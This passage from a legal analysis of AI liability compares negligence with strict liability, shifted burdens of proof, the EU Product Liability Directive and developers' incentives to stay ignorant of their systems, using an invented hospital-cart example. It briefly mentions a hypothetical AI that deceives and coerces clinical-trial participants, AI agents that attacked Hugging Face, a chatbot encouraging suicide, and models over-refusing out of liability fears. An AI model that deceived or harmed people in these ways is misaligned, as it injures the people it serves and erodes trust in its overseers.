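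With the other figures unchanged, a developer with more than $30 billion in assets would adopt the comprehensive regime if the negligence standard required it. Under strict liability, it would do so only with more than $37.5 billion. If the court required only the advanced regime, a developer with $100 billion would adopt just that regime under negligence but the comprehensive one under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's point about insolvency is therefore strongest for developers that are small relative to the harm they could cause, and where courts set a standard that those developers can afford.

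It also depends on courts judging care accurately, which an inspectable design could help them do. The advanced regime beats the basic one by only $10 million. If a developer that had adopted the advanced regime still faced a 40 per cent chance of losing its case, its expected payments would rise by $10 million, erasing that advantage. The advantage also disappears if courts too often clear developers that used the basic regime. Even if courts never wrongly punish a careful firm, the advanced regime is worth paying for only if a developer with the basic regime would face more than an 80 per cent chance of losing. Test records and minutes may be enough to show which regime a developer ran, but they may not settle a dispute over what the developer told the system to pursue.

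*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses as a different remedy for harms that no firm could pay for. Near misses are smaller accidents that suggest the system could have caused a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug, and one hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000. The developer would therefore pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

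This remedy would make readability valuable even under strict liability. To arrive at the 0.2 per cent, the jury would have to judge how much worse things could have gone. Weil says the system may have failed in a small way because it had narrow goals, a short time horizon or a poor grasp of its situation. If the system were opaque, the experts on both sides would have to guess at the reason. An explicit objective could show that the system's only goal was to fill its quota of participants, which might save the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, or it could show a much more alarming goal.

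Weil acknowledges two serious legal obstacles: courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the compensation. Here punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. The method also needs enough near misses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there were ten. Requiring developers to carry insurance is another possible response to insolvency.

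Both approaches assume that companies respond to small chances of enormous losses. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that managers tend to put such risks aside instead of investing to prevent them. If so, all the totals in the table overstate what liability can achieve under either rule.

### Whether negligence reaches the choice of design

The figures for the two carts treated negligence as a question about the multiplier. A claimant could go further and argue that building the trained cart was itself negligent because the maker could have built a readable one. Weil doubts that courts would go that far. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, he points out, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask whether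 AI companies used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with certain high-level features. Choosing an end-to-end trained system over a readable one resembles choosing an SUV over a lighter car, so by Weil's reasoning courts probably wouldn't treat that choice as negligent.

In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil goes further. He argues that some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court may be unable to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. In his view, the problem in such cases is the decision to develop or release the system at all, which he thinks negligence law cannot reach because that decision concerns the activity level.

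Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can also count as a lack of care, and courts have sometimes treated such decisions that way. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. Courts don't question the truck driver's scenic route because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing an AI system that might do serious harm in unpredictable ways.

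He also looked for AI developers that had defended themselves by calling their model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. In his view, a developer that admitted it could not control a dangerous model and released it anyway would invite punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan is persuasive about the worst cases, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. A judge seems very unlikely to dismiss that claim on the ground that the developer's mistake was to release the product at all. But the comparison to a drug too harmful for anyone to use sets a very high bar, and few AI models with millions of satisfied users would meet it. The early lawsuits also show only what developers argue at the start of a case, not what juries decide. Weil's point about the SUV remains strong for a developer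 that chose a common, useful and opaque design when a readable one would have been somewhat safer.

The comparison fits the cart's maker less well, because the maker is more like a carmaker than a driver. Courts compare designs in product liability cases, as Barr did with the Camry and the Corolla. But someone injured by a frontier model would struggle to find a readable alternative with similar abilities.

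Reasonable care would not normally require a developer to invent an inspectable design. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, writes that courts would not expect a reasonable AI modeller to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. But following the rest of the industry isn't a complete defence, because an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care. Choi also considers holding AI developers to the customary care standard that applies to doctors. Because that standard accepts minority schools of practice, it would protect developers who chose an inspectable design as well as those who did not.

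Industry standards could change what counts as reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in American negligence cases because courts look at reasonable practice and not just common practice. If a respected standard called for readable objectives in hospital robots, a maker that ignored it would have to justify that choice. Hyperdimensional suggests going further and protecting companies that follow best practices from liability. Developers would then have a strong reason to adopt readable objectives if the best practices included them, and much less reason otherwise.

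Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* comes closest to making inspectability a legal duty. He argues that the Hand formula does not work for opaque systems because nobody can say how much effort it would take to ensure that a network with billions of parameters never fails in an unusual situation. Without a value for B, courts tend to reason backwards from the accident and assume that the developer was careless. This error undermines the incentive in Ramakrishnan's example because it punishes developers who took care. Htin would put the burden on the developer, who can build in interpretability features during training for less than it would cost all the system's users to supervise a black box. He gives no figures, though, and a court would also have to count the performance penalty as part of B.

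### Proving causation through an opaque system

Negligence claimants must also prove causation, and Weil argues that opacity makes this especially hard for people injured by AI. Suppose a developer skipped some safety tests and its model later gave dangerous advice. The injured person must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model. This may be impossible if nobody can trace how the model produced the advice. Under strict liability, the injured person only has to link the advice to the injury. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, makes a similar case for its model bill on strict liability, arguing that victims cannot prove fault when the choices about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few companies.

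Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the usual rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reasoning that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of the kind of accident that happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. The malfunction doctrine can also help plaintiffs prove the negligence itself.

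The first chatbot cases give some support to Ramakrishnan's argument that courts can judge a developer by its conduct, even if its model is a black box. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could launch before a Google product. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly. A jury could settle that dispute using emails and calendars, without examining the network's weights.

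This reply works best where there is plenty of conduct to examine and the accident is of a familiar kind. Ramakrishnan relies partly on accident rates, which exist for fleets of cars but not for the first cyberattack of a new type. Judges also have discretion over whether to relax the proof of causation, and he says they are more generous when the evidence of carelessness is strong. A claimant with weak evidence of both carelessness and causation can therefore expect little help. Weil's objection still holds for cases in which the developer did most things right but skipped one test that might have mattered.

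The planner cart does not have this gap. Its log shows that any multiplier above 8 would have made it wait, so proof that a careful maker would have used a higher number also proves causation. The consequences for the maker depend on which of these scholars has described the courts correctly. If Weil is right, an opaque design protects careless makers from many claims, and giving up that protection is expensive. If Ramakrishnan is right, an opaque design gives careless makers little protection, but careful makers also gain less from a readable one, because they could clear themselves with their testing records.

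### Rewards for new safety methods

Weil's case for strict liability bears most directly on inspectable design because making frontier models readable would require research that no court is likely to demand. He argues that under negligence, a developer has little reason to go beyond well-established precautions, since it owes nothing once it has taken them. Under strict liability, it gains from anything that reduces harm, including untried methods. The likely responses he lists include changes to a system's high-level architecture and more spending on interpretability research. Weil also says that Ramakrishnan and his co-authors accepted in an earlier article that only strict liability has this advantage. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, likewise finds that making companies pay regardless of fault can encourage safety innovation more than negligence does, though only under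 certain conditions.

Choi identifies a weakness in this argument. Strict liability puts a developer's knowledge to use only if the developer knows how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, it just adds a penalty. The penalty could still lead to research, but Weil himself warns that developers will tend to invest too little in safety research even if they have to pay for the harm they cause, because the benefits of that research spread to everyone. A company that discovered how to build readable models might soon see its competitors using the method.

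Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause while they capture only part of the benefit. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to hurt themselves, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the information was unjustified. Weil would use subsidies to address the benefits that developers don't capture. Ramakrishnan responds that even a heavily subsidised developer would want to block any answer that might lead to a lawsuit, so the subsidy would have to target particular capabilities in particular circumstances.

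Legal scholars disagree about when strict liability should apply to AI. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes blanket strict liability because an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different uses and harms. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have, and that the added cost could exceed any gain in safety. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue that strict liability would spare juries from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was. He concedes that courts have usually reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical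 harm, not data theft.

American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for frontier AI on their own. Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous items, as opposed to the people who use them. The Third Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and more people are using powerful models. A developer choosing a design today will therefore probably face negligence liability, perhaps with some product liability, unless a legislature changes the law.

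If one does, the developer will look for the cheapest way to reduce harm, which may not be a new architecture. The cart's maker could lower the top speed. A chatbot company could, within weeks, make its model refuse more questions about medicines. Strict liability would reward an inspectable design only if the design prevented more harm per dollar than measures like these, or prevented harm that they could not.

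## Rules of proof that make opaque systems costly to defend

An opaque design can protect its maker because the injured person usually bears the burden of proof. But some rules move the burden to the maker, or let a court presume what the injured person cannot prove. The maker of an opaque system may then have to disprove something it cannot check.

### The planner as a reasonable alternative design

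Suppose the trained cart hits the hospital visitor and she sues its maker for a design defect. Her lawyers present the planner cart as the reasonable alternative design. In states that follow the Third Restatement, she must show that the maker could feasibly have used this design when it sold the trained cart, that the design would have reduced or avoided the risk that injured her, and that the trained cart was not reasonably safe without it.

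Feasibility is easy to show if another company already sells planners to hospitals, but would be much harder to show if they existed only in a university laboratory.

To show that a planner would have prevented the injury, her expert takes the positions of the cart and the visitor from the trained cart's log and runs the planner's calculation on them. With a multiplier of 20 the planner waits, but with a multiplier of 4 it breaks her ankle too. She therefore has to propose a readable cart with a multiplier above 8 and explain why a reasonable maker would have set it that high. The maker's lawyers will look for a fault in the camera system, because if the trained cart never detected the visitor and planners use similar cameras, a planner would have hit her whatever its multiplier.

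The jury then weighs the two designs, counting the performance penalty in full against the readable one. Suppose it accepts that the planner's lower accident risk is worth $20,000 a year. If the planner costs $5,000 a year more to run and its slower deliveries cost another $10,000, the visitor wins, because the added safety is worth more than the $15,000 it costs. If the slower deliveries cost $40,000, she loses.

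The jury counts injuries avoided in this calculation, so it gives the planner no credit for being readable, even though that makes an investigation quicker. The visitor also doesn't have to propose the planner as her alternative design. If a soft bumper costing $1,000 a year would have prevented her ankle injury, most lawyers would rather argue for the bumper.

California puts more of the burden of proof on the maker. Ramakrishnan reproduces the state's standard jury instruction, under which the claimant must prove only that the defendant made or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The maker then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and disadvantages.

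Gaps in the evidence now hurt the maker. If nobody can tell how often the trained cart would choose speed over caution, its maker will struggle to prove that the risk is small. It could still prove this with injury figures from a million logged deliveries, which would require good records but not a readable objective. The planner's advantage is greatest when the product is new and has no such history, because the planner's maker can at least show the jury the rule its cart follows.

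Some courts also use a consumer-expectations test, which asks whether the product was as safe as its users would expect. Only the product's behaviour matters under this test, so a readable objective gives no advantage. The test also works badly for bystanders like the visitor. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which someone turned fertiliser into a weapon. A federal appeals court rejected an injured person's claim against the manufacturer because she could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

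Design-defect law fits frontier models poorly. Ramakrishnan points out that developers discover a model's weights through automated trial and error rather than designing them. Asking jurors about "an alternative design" may only confuse them when the complaint is that better testing would have caught a dangerous tendency, or that human reviewers failed to notice someone misusing the model. Both complaints fit more naturally into a negligence claim.

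A court can plausibly treat the *system prompt*, the developer's written high-level instructions to the model, as part of the design. Suppose the prompt told a chatbot to put great weight on pleasing users, and the chatbot then went along with someone's psychotic delusions. The claimant could propose other wording, which would cost almost nothing to adopt. The prompt, as the readable part of a mostly opaque system, may therefore be the easiest part to attack as a defective design.

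### Whether an AI model is a product

The cart is a machine, so product liability plainly covers it, whereas a chatbot's developer can argue that it provides a service. The 2025 *Garcia* ruling went against that argument, but the court was deciding only whether the case could proceed. According to Ramakrishnan, the case and four related ones settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling. Other courts need not follow it. A Missouri appeals court has held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, while a California trial court held that social media platforms are not, though it let the negligence claims against them continue.

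Even if courts everywhere followed *Garcia*, American product liability would cover only products that someone sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan notes that this excludes models that a developer uses only internally, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Garcia* lets claimants bring design-defect claims, but how much readable objectives or good records matter as evidence depends on the tests for those claims.

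The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would create a national rule letting people sue AI developers under standards based on product liability. It was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan surveyed the field in 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Because the bill borrows from product liability, a readable design would probably matter mainly as a possible alternative to the design the developer used. California has already enacted a narrower rule that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. This removes a defense that makers of opaque systems would be the most likely to use, but it does not require anyone to explain what the system was doing.

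### Inferring fault from a malfunction

Under the malfunction doctrine, a claimant doesn't need to identify the defect. Many states accept a clear malfunction as enough evidence of a defect for a product case to reach the jury. Barr's argument by elimination about the Camry had a similar structure.

Negligence law has an older counterpart, *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. One version depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control over the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks that test would do little to separate careless AI developers from careful ones. He prefers the version that depends on whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent, and he wants courts to adapt it to AI.

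His proposal needs a definition of malfunction, and he offers two. Under the first, a model malfunctions when it behaves much as a human would in committing a serious crime or an intentional tort. Under the second, it malfunctions when it violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or other people. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions.

In the milder form of the proposal, a claimant who shows a malfunction can take the case to a jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. The jury may then find the developer negligent, but doesn't have to. In the stronger form, the jury must find for the claimant unless the developer proves that it was probably not negligent. In both forms, the claimant still has to prove causation. Ramakrishnan argues that even the milder form would help people who can't find an expert, since many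 specialists used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Courts already apply the malfunction doctrine in product cases, but the version for AI negligence is still a proposal.

The stronger form could change the value of a readable design, as the invented figures for the two carts show. Suppose that shifting the burden leaves the risks of an accident unchanged but raises the visitor's chance of winning from 40 to 70 per cent against the trained cart's maker, from 10 to 15 per cent against a planner's maker whose file shows care, and from 80 to 90 per cent against one whose file shows carelessness.

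| Expected liability per year | Visitor must prove negligence | Maker must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cart | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Planner, file shows care | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Planner, file shows carelessness | $64,000 | $72,000 |

A careful maker now saves $58,000 a year by choosing the planner, up from $32,000. A careless maker used to save $24,000 by choosing the trained cart, but now saves only $2,000 because opacity no longer gives it much protection.

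These results assume that the trained cart's maker has little evidence to offer in its defence. If good testing records reduced the visitor's chance of winning to 20 per cent, the trained cart's expected liability would be $20,000, and the careful maker would save only $8,000 by choosing the planner. Under the doctrine, a developer benefits from anything that persuades a jury it took care, and a readable objective is only one way to do that.

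An inspectable design helps its maker most when it narrows the dispute. Suppose a planner with a multiplier of 20 squeezed past the visitor because its software rated the closeness at 0.1 instead of 0.5. Squeezing past then scored 2 + 2 = 4, low enough to beat waiting. The maker can show that the multiplier was sensible and the closeness rating was wrong, so it only has to defend how it tested the component that produced the rating. The trained cart's maker cannot say which part of the network went wrong, so it has to defend the whole training process. The inspectable design gives less of an advantage if a bag was hanging over the camera, because both makers can show the jury the same camera image.

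A chatbot's developer is usually in the trained cart's position, even if it has written down what it wants the chatbot to do. A policy that the chatbot must never encourage suicide shows good intentions, but the chatbot encouraged it anyway, so the jury will want to know how the developer checked that the policy worked. Mukherjee and Chang describe their evidentiary framework as both a sword and a shield, and their example suggests another use for a readable goal. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent deploys others that copy protected material on a huge scale. A record of each agent's goal and who set it could help a developer show that the instruction to copy came from somewhere else in the chain.

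One objection to Ramakrishnan's proposal is that claimants would investigate less if they could win without proving fault. Lawsuits over cars have helped uncover dangerous products and prompt recalls. Ramakrishnan replies that claimants will still look for evidence of bad conduct because it can increase their damages, and that it is arguably wrong to make an injured person pay for an investigation so that the public can learn from it. If he is right, careful developers would rely more on a readable objective under the doctrine to defend themselves, while claimants would need it less because they could win without it.

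### The European Union's presumptions

European law is about to adopt similar presumptions for product cases. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so it seems to cover some internal uses that American product liability does not. Only natural persons can recover damages under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face would have to rely on other national law. Recovery is also limited to death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data.

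A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and any ability to keep learning after release. The listed circumstances don't include whether anyone can read the product's objective. Under the Directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so the visitor couldn't win just by pointing to the planner.

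The EU Product Liability Directive makes it easier for claimants to get evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the maker to present that evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are reasonable. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's update, calls this a significant change for countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. It adds that a company may have to compile and organise material instead of just handing over documents.

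The planner's maker could comply by producing the cost function, the file history and a page of explanation. The trained cart's maker could hand over the weights, but nobody could read them. It would be hard to argue that the maker had withheld an explanation that never existed. A judge might order it to run interpretability tools on the network, or might decide that this would cost too much. The disclosure rule therefore rewards good records, and a readable objective mainly makes compliance cheaper.

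The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But the court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of that defect. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

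The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely. Opacity itself can therefore count against a maker. Suppose it is debatable whether squeezing past the visitor was an obvious malfunction. In a claim against the trained cart's maker, the visitor's expert could testify that nobody can trace the decision through the network, and point to a series of near misses in the logs. That testimony would be useless against the planner's maker, because any engineer can redo the calculation. The visitor would have to show from the file that the planner's cart was unsafe, which would be easy with a multiplier of 4 and hard with 20.

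The maker of a safe cart with a readable system could therefore avoid this presumption, while the maker of an equally safe trained cart might have to rebut it. Rebutting it would mean showing that the product was safe enough, rather than that the maker took care. Minutes of a thorough approval meeting would help a developer answer Ramakrishnan's inference of negligence, but would do little against a presumption of defect. Test results and injury rates would help with both.

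### The defence for defects nobody could discover

The Directive also has a defence that could favour opaque systems. A maker is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product or while the product was still under its control. The maker of a trained system could argue that no existing method would have revealed what its network had learned, but the planner's maker could hardly use this defence for a multiplier of 4, which anyone could have read.

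That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a maker can know about a defect without being able to explain it. If testing the trained cart in a few thousand simulated corridors would have revealed that it brushes past people, the defect was discoverable, even if nobody could have found it in the weights. The period also lasts as long as the maker controls the product, and being able to send it updates can count as control. As interpretability tools improve, fewer defects will count as undiscoverable. The defence seems most useful for rare behaviour that appears only in conditions nobody thought to test.

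The defence will not be available everywhere. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep its long-standing exclusion of the defence, while Germany will allow it except for genetically engineered products. Governments can also introduce new exclusions for particular types of product, provided the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could use this power to deny the defence to makers of opaque AI systems, which would make a readable objective considerably more valuable there.

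### When the European rules take effect

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the date forward by one day. Products released earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so a cart sold on 8 December and an identical one sold the next day could lead to very different lawsuits.

National governments have until 9 December to pass the necessary laws, and many look likely to be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky,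 *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive does not directly bind private companies, so these delays leave claimants without the full benefit of the new rules.

Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish draft laws word the Directive's "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, which could help claimants invoke the presumption against opaque systems. The Directive generally forbids national laws that are stricter or more lenient than its text, so courts may have to decide whether this wording is allowed.

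In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for negligence, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims while leaving each country to define fault (Kim, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*). The Commission has since withdrawn it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with a member of the European Parliament who wants a new approach. Lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, someone who sues an AI developer for negligence in Europe depends on national rules of proof.

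Kim objects to treating AI systems as unpredictable black boxes. She argues that doing so can lead courts to overlook the people whose conduct contributed to a harm. It could also make courts too willing to believe that a defect was undiscoverable.

### Lost records and records that never existed

A maker might want to delete evidence that would hurt its case. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. If it fails to do so and the records cannot be restored or replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Some state courts are stricter.

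This rule is in force, but it protects only records that exist. It would not have helped Jean Bookout, because her Camry's software never kept a log of its errors. The planner's maker must keep the file showing the cut from 20 to 4, but the trained cart's maker has no such file. The European Directive has a similar gap. It penalises a maker for failing to disclose evidence at its disposal, but has no separate rule for evidence the maker destroyed or never created.

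The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill of July 2026, would go further by requiring developers to keep certain records for at least six years after releasing a frontier model. These include logs of the model's behaviour, test results, incident reports and records of who could override it or shut it down. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference without finding bad intent. The list doesn't include old versions of the model, though investigators may want to question them. METR could not do this after the Hugging Face attack.

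The bill would also make every frontier model a product and specify what courts must consider in deciding whether one is defective. Some factors concern security measures and testing before release, which a developer would prove with good records. Another is whether the model gave people "a genuine capacity" to "understand, direct, and countermand its operations", so that someone could have prevented the harm. This factor comes closer to rewarding a readable objective than any other rule discussed here. For models that work autonomously within set limits, the court would also consider whether the developer had specified those limits and safety constraints at the design stage.

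A developer could not win simply by showing that nobody knows how to build a readable frontier model, because following the state of the art would not automatically protect it. But it could satisfy much of this factor with live monitoring, human approval of each action and a stop button that works in time, even if the network's goals remained unreadable. A claimant might answer that people watching an agent won't know when to stop it if they cannot tell what it is trying to achieve.

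The bill is a template for state legislatures and has no legal force unless one adopts it. It would not apply to the hospital carts, because it excludes models built and used for a single well-defined task. Even for a frontier model, the factor concerns what people could have done before the harm occurred, so it would not help a developer whose system's objective became useful only in the investigation afterwards.

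## Why liability can discourage developers from examining their own systems

The rules on missing records can penalise a developer that hides or loses evidence, but they have little effect on one that never looked for any. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits can make AI companies investigate their systems less. Companies already have reason to avoid bad test results, which can hurt their reputation and attract scrutiny. Liability adds another reason, because a company's findings may help the people who sue it.

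### What it costs to find out

Suppose the trained cart's maker is considering an audit that would show the cart tends to brush past people. The report would link the cart to a type of injury, which would help a claimant prove causation. It would also prove that the maker knew about the danger. American juries can award punitive damages against a defendant that consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk, so a maker that read the report and did nothing would be much worse off than one that never ordered it. The maker could fix the problem instead, but the fix might cost more than it saved in liability.

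Some invented figures show when this happens. The cart has a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a $10 million injury. A fix would halve that risk and cost the maker $40,000 a year in slower deliveries. The fix is worthwhile for society because it averts $50,000 of expected harm a year. The audit is free. In a negligence case, the visitor has a 40 per cent chance of winning if the maker never looked, 20 per cent if it looked and fixed the problem, and 80 per cent if it looked and did nothing. If she wins in the last case, the jury doubles her damages. Under strict liability she always wins, and if the maker looked and did nothing, there is an 80 per cent chance that the jury doubles the award.

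The bottom two rows of the table change one assumption: without the maker's own research, claimants can prove that the product caused the injury only 30 per cent of the time. That rate would be surprisingly low for a broken ankle, but it is quite possible for a chatbot user's breakdown or a cyberattack.

| Yearly cost to the maker | Never looks | Looks and fixes | Looks and does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
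| Negligence, cause obvious | $40,000 | $50,000 | $160,000 |
| Strict liability, cause obvious | $100,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Negligence, cause hard to prove | $12,000 | $50,000 | $160,000 |
| Strict liability, cause hard to prove | $30,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |

When the cause is obvious, the maker saves $10,000 a year under negligence by not examining its system. Under strict liability, the maker gains by examining it, because it pays for every injury anyway and can prevent some of them. Ramakrishnan nevertheless considers strict liability a partial cure at best, because punitive damages would remain. Abolishing them would weaken deterrence, since compensation alone can be too small to make companies careful.

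When the cause of a harm is hard to prove, strict liability discourages developers from examining their systems more than negligence does. Under negligence, a developer that examines its system and fixes the problems it finds pays $38,000 a year more than one that doesn't look, and under strict liability it pays $60,000 more.

A maker that builds the planner cannot stay in the first column, because anyone at the company can open the settings file and see the 4, so a jury will easily believe that the company knew. The trained cart's maker can stay there without deciding to avoid an audit, because little can be learned from the cart's network until someone pays for a study. A firm that expects to find expensive problems therefore has a reason to prefer a design it cannot read. This protection is incomplete, because a court may decide that a reasonable maker would have tested the cart, and the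 40 per cent in the example allows for that possibility.

Ramakrishnan thinks these incentives may be especially strong in AI. Carmakers and chemical companies have regulators that can demand tests or punish nondisclosure, but AI developers have no comparable regulator. He notes, however, that California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose some of their precautions. He warns against assuming that AI companies act purely out of self-interest, but sees no reason to expect them to be much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

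### Untested chemicals

Ramakrishnan draws on Wagner (1997), *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, which distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Researchers would have to feed a chemical to three million animals and compare them with three million others to show with 95 per cent confidence that it causes cancer in fewer than one in a million, and no one will ever run that experiment. But many chemicals have not had even the basic safety tests that a manufacturer could carry out.

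Courts make the injured person bear any scientific uncertainty, because she must produce research showing that the product can cause her type of illness. A manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, since neither its victims nor the government is likely to do it. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". Testing the product risks giving claimants the evidence they lack. Some states protect companies whose research was state of the art, but claimants usually choose where to sue, and a jury may still decide that the testing fell slightly short.

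According to Wagner, more than 80 per cent of the chemicals then on the market had no toxicity research. The figure fits her argument but doesn't show how much of the gap liability caused, and she also blames markets and regulators. Her argument is mainly about illnesses that appear years after exposure. Causation is usually much easier to prove when the injury is immediate, so ignorance would protect the cart's maker less than it would protect a chatbot company whose product slowly worsens a user's delusions.

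Wagner wrote that it would be surprising if manufacturers ever voluntarily researched long-term hazards, but AI companies do a lot of voluntary safety research and publish some of it, including studies of hidden objectives in their own models. Liability hasn't stopped them from studying their own systems, though it may still influence which questions they pursue after a worrying result and how much they write down.

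A chemical company cannot change how many mice it takes to detect a rare cancer, but an AI developer that chooses between a planner and a trained network partly determines what anyone can find out about its system. If courts treat uncertainty about a trained network as they treat uncertainty about chemicals, the injured person will bear the cost of the developer's choice of design.

### Publishing a model's weights

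Ramakrishnan applies the argument to a decision that AI developers already face. A developer can host a model on its own servers, where it can log what customers do, or publish the model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own computers (*open-weight release*). Publishing brings a greater risk of misuse. But if criminals use a published model in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to prove which model it was, whereas they might have been able to identify a hosted model from its logs.

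Suppose a hosted model has a 1 per cent yearly risk of enabling a $100 million attack, and victims could use its logs to prove the connection 90 per cent of the time. Publishing the weights would triple the risk but would cut the chance of proof to 20 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer's expected damages are $900,000 a year if it hosts the model and $600,000 if it publishes the weights, so it saves money by publishing even though the expected harm is three times as high.

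Negligence law can weaken the incentive to publish a model's weights, because a jury may find that publishing them was itself careless. Suppose victims who can prove the connection then have a 20 per cent chance of proving fault against a developer that hosted the model, and a 50 per cent chance against one that published it. Hosting would now cost the developer $180,000 a year and publishing $300,000. Publishing would still be cheaper if the chance of proving fault against the publisher were below 30 per cent.

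Publishing a model's weights has more mixed effects on inspectability than on safety. Outside researchers can study published weights directly, and Ramakrishnan counts independent safety research among the benefits of open release. But publishing also makes the network's use harder to trace, and someone investigating a cyberattack would want to trace that use as well as examine the network.

### Data breaches without written reports

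Data breaches provide the clearest evidence that fear of lawsuits can change an investigation. After a breach, companies often have an outside lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators. *Attorney-client privilege*, which keeps legal advice confidential, may then cover what the investigators tell the lawyer. A related rule protects documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Claimants usually cannot demand material that either rule protects.

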